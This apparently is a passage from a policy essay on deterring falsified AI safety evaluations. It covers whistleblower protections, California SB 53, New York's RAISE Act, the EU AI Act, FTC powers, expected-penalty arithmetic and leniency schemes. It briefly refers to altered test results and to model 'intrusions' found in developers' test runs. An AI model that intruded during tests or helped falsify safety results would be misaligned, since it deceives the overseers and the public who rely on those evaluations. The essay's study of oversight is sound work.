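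OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details of the 2026 dismissals, such as the researchers' privacy or the chance of a lawsuit, but it can still publish the rule. Employees need to know which assessors they may talk to, which subjects need approval and who can give that approval at short notice. The company should also give a dismissed safety researcher its reasons in writing and let someone outside her chain of management review them.

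A clear rule can silence employees as effectively as a vague one if it ensures that their employer finds out when they speak up, as OpenAI's rule on unapproved conversations with Apollo does. Employees therefore also need a confidential way to reach someone who can investigate.

### The law in December 2026

California's Senate Bill 53 provides such a route for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them if they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

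These rules might not have helped Korbak. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list of people an employee may report to, so the law doesn't specifically protect conversations with them. An engineer from another team who notices an altered result may not count as a covered employee, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or violation to the government.

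The bill also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not lie about whether it followed its safety framework. The bill exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, in ways such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The harm from a company's lie about its dose assistant would almost certainly fall outside this definition, even if the lie killed several patients in different hospitals.

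New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and the attorney general can sue over false statements. The Act contains no whistleblower protections of its own.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with deliberate attacks, and to assess and reduce the serious risks they find. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a company that gives it misleading information. It can also fine companies for negligence, without proving that anybody lied.

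| Law | False claims it covers | Maximum penalty for the company | What the person who reports gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Claims for federal money | Three times the loss, plus a penalty per claim | 15 to 30% of the money; protection from retaliation |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk; compliance with the company's framework | $1 million per violation | Protection for some safety staff |
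| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Required safety documents and reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Nothing specific |
| EU AI Act | Information given to the Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Protection under EU whistleblower rules |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Deceptive claims to consumers | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Nothing specific |

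The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive claims about ordinary products such as the dose assistant. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The inquiry had opened in the summer, and its existence does not mean the FTC has found wrongdoing.

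The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which, like subpoenas, can force a company to hand over documents or answer questions under oath. It could use them to obtain test logs and internal messages that buyers will never see. That power may be more valuable than the penalties, which are weak for a first offence. In 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had put the figure at 53%. Workado had to stop making claims it couldn't support and notify its customers, but it paid no fine.

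### Detection and the size of the penalty

The Soviet director in the earlier example lied because his bonus of 0.3 of a year's salary was larger than his expected penalty, a 5% chance of losing three years' salary. If the chance of detection rises to 20%, the expected penalty goes from 0.15 to 0.6 of a year's salary, and he no longer gains by lying. To reach the same expected penalty with a 5% chance of detection, the state would have to take 12 years' salary from him, which he probably doesn't have.

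A small increase in each insider's likelihood of reporting can greatly raise the chance of detection. Suppose ten people know about a falsified test, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 5% (1 − 0.995^10). If each person's chance rises to 2.2%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 20%. This assumes that someone acts on the report. Employees at Sapa reported falsified results at least twice, but the falsification continued, so a report to the wrong manager shouldn't count as detection.

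Research on crime generally supports the emphasis on detection. Harrison cites work by the economist Jeffrey Grogger, who found that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. The Soviet approach was nearly the opposite, forgiving offenders for years and imposing long prison sentences for a few months.

Detection is not enough if the penalty is trivial, though. OpenAI, with revenue of over $40 billion a year, earns $1 million, the maximum for one violation in California, in about 13 minutes. Suppose that delaying a model would cost the company $100 million. Falsifying a report to avoid the delay would be cheaper than reporting honestly, even if the company were certain to be caught and fined for one violation. The maximum European fine would be about $1.2 billion. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected fine is $60 million, still less than the cost of the delay, but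 at 20% it is $240 million. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the real figures would be lower. A company may well worry more about its customers and share price than about any fine.

Fines on a company may also have little effect on the person who altered the result. Dennis Balius of Sapa and Elaine Thomas of Bradken went to prison, and staff in other laboratories probably noticed that more than what the companies paid.

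### Whether penalties stop companies from looking

Some people object that heavy penalties discourage companies from looking for problems. The law professor Jennifer Arlen made a version of this argument in 1994. She argued that closer monitoring of employees deters some crimes but also uncovers others, for which the government can then punish the company. If the second effect is large enough, a higher fine leads to less monitoring.

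Suppose a developer suspects that one of its old safety tests was wrong. The penalty is $50 million, and there is a 10% chance that an outsider will discover the error. If the developer leaves the test alone, its expected penalty is $5 million. If it investigates, finds the error and reports it, it pays the full $50 million. A company that thinks only about money will leave the test alone.

Penalties that discourage developers from looking for misbehaviour are a serious problem for AI, because much of what outsiders know about misbehaving models comes from developers' own disclosures. Anthropic found three intrusions by reviewing 141,006 test runs. A law that fined it heavily for each intrusion would have given it a good reason not to review the runs.

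One answer is to penalise companies for not looking. Under the False Claims Act, a company "knows" that a claim is false if it deliberately avoids finding out or recklessly ignores the truth. The European fines for negligence work similarly. Compulsory monthly log reviews would also make it harder for a developer to stay ignorant on purpose.

The other answer is leniency for companies that confess promptly. In the example, the developer will report the error only if reporting costs less than $5 million, so the discount on the penalty has to exceed 90%. If outsiders had a 40% chance of finding the error, a discount of just over 60% would be enough. The discount in the False Claims Act looks too small by this standard. A company that reports a fraud within 30 days and cooperates fully may owe double the government's loss instead of triple, so it gains by confessing only if it thinks the chance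 of being caught is above two thirds.

Leniency has worked against price-fixing cartels, which depend on collusion just as falsified tests often do. Since 1993, the first member of an American cartel to confess has been able to escape prosecution automatically if no investigation is under way, while the others face heavy penalties. Each member therefore has to worry that another will confess first. The economist Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that this policy raised the detection rate of cartels by 62% and cut their formation rate by 59%. Both figures are rough because he had to infer them from the cartels that prosecutors discovered.

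Aviation offers a model for handling honest mistakes. American pilots can report a safety problem to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator will generally not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

Leniency could encourage falsification if a developer could release a model using a false test result, earn money from it for a year, and confess only when about to be exposed. The reduced penalty should therefore go only to companies that come forward before that point, hand over the original logs and give up what they earned from the false pass. It should not cover the people who knowingly falsified the result. Bradken reported its discrepancies to the Navy, but it would have been a poor candidate for leniency because it suggested that they were not fraud.

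An insider who reports a false result to her manager also needs protection, because if the company quickly discloses it, she could lose a reward she would have received by going straight to the government. The SEC's rules deal with this by treating a whistleblower who reports internally as if she had come to the agency on the same day, provided that she reports to the agency within 120 days.
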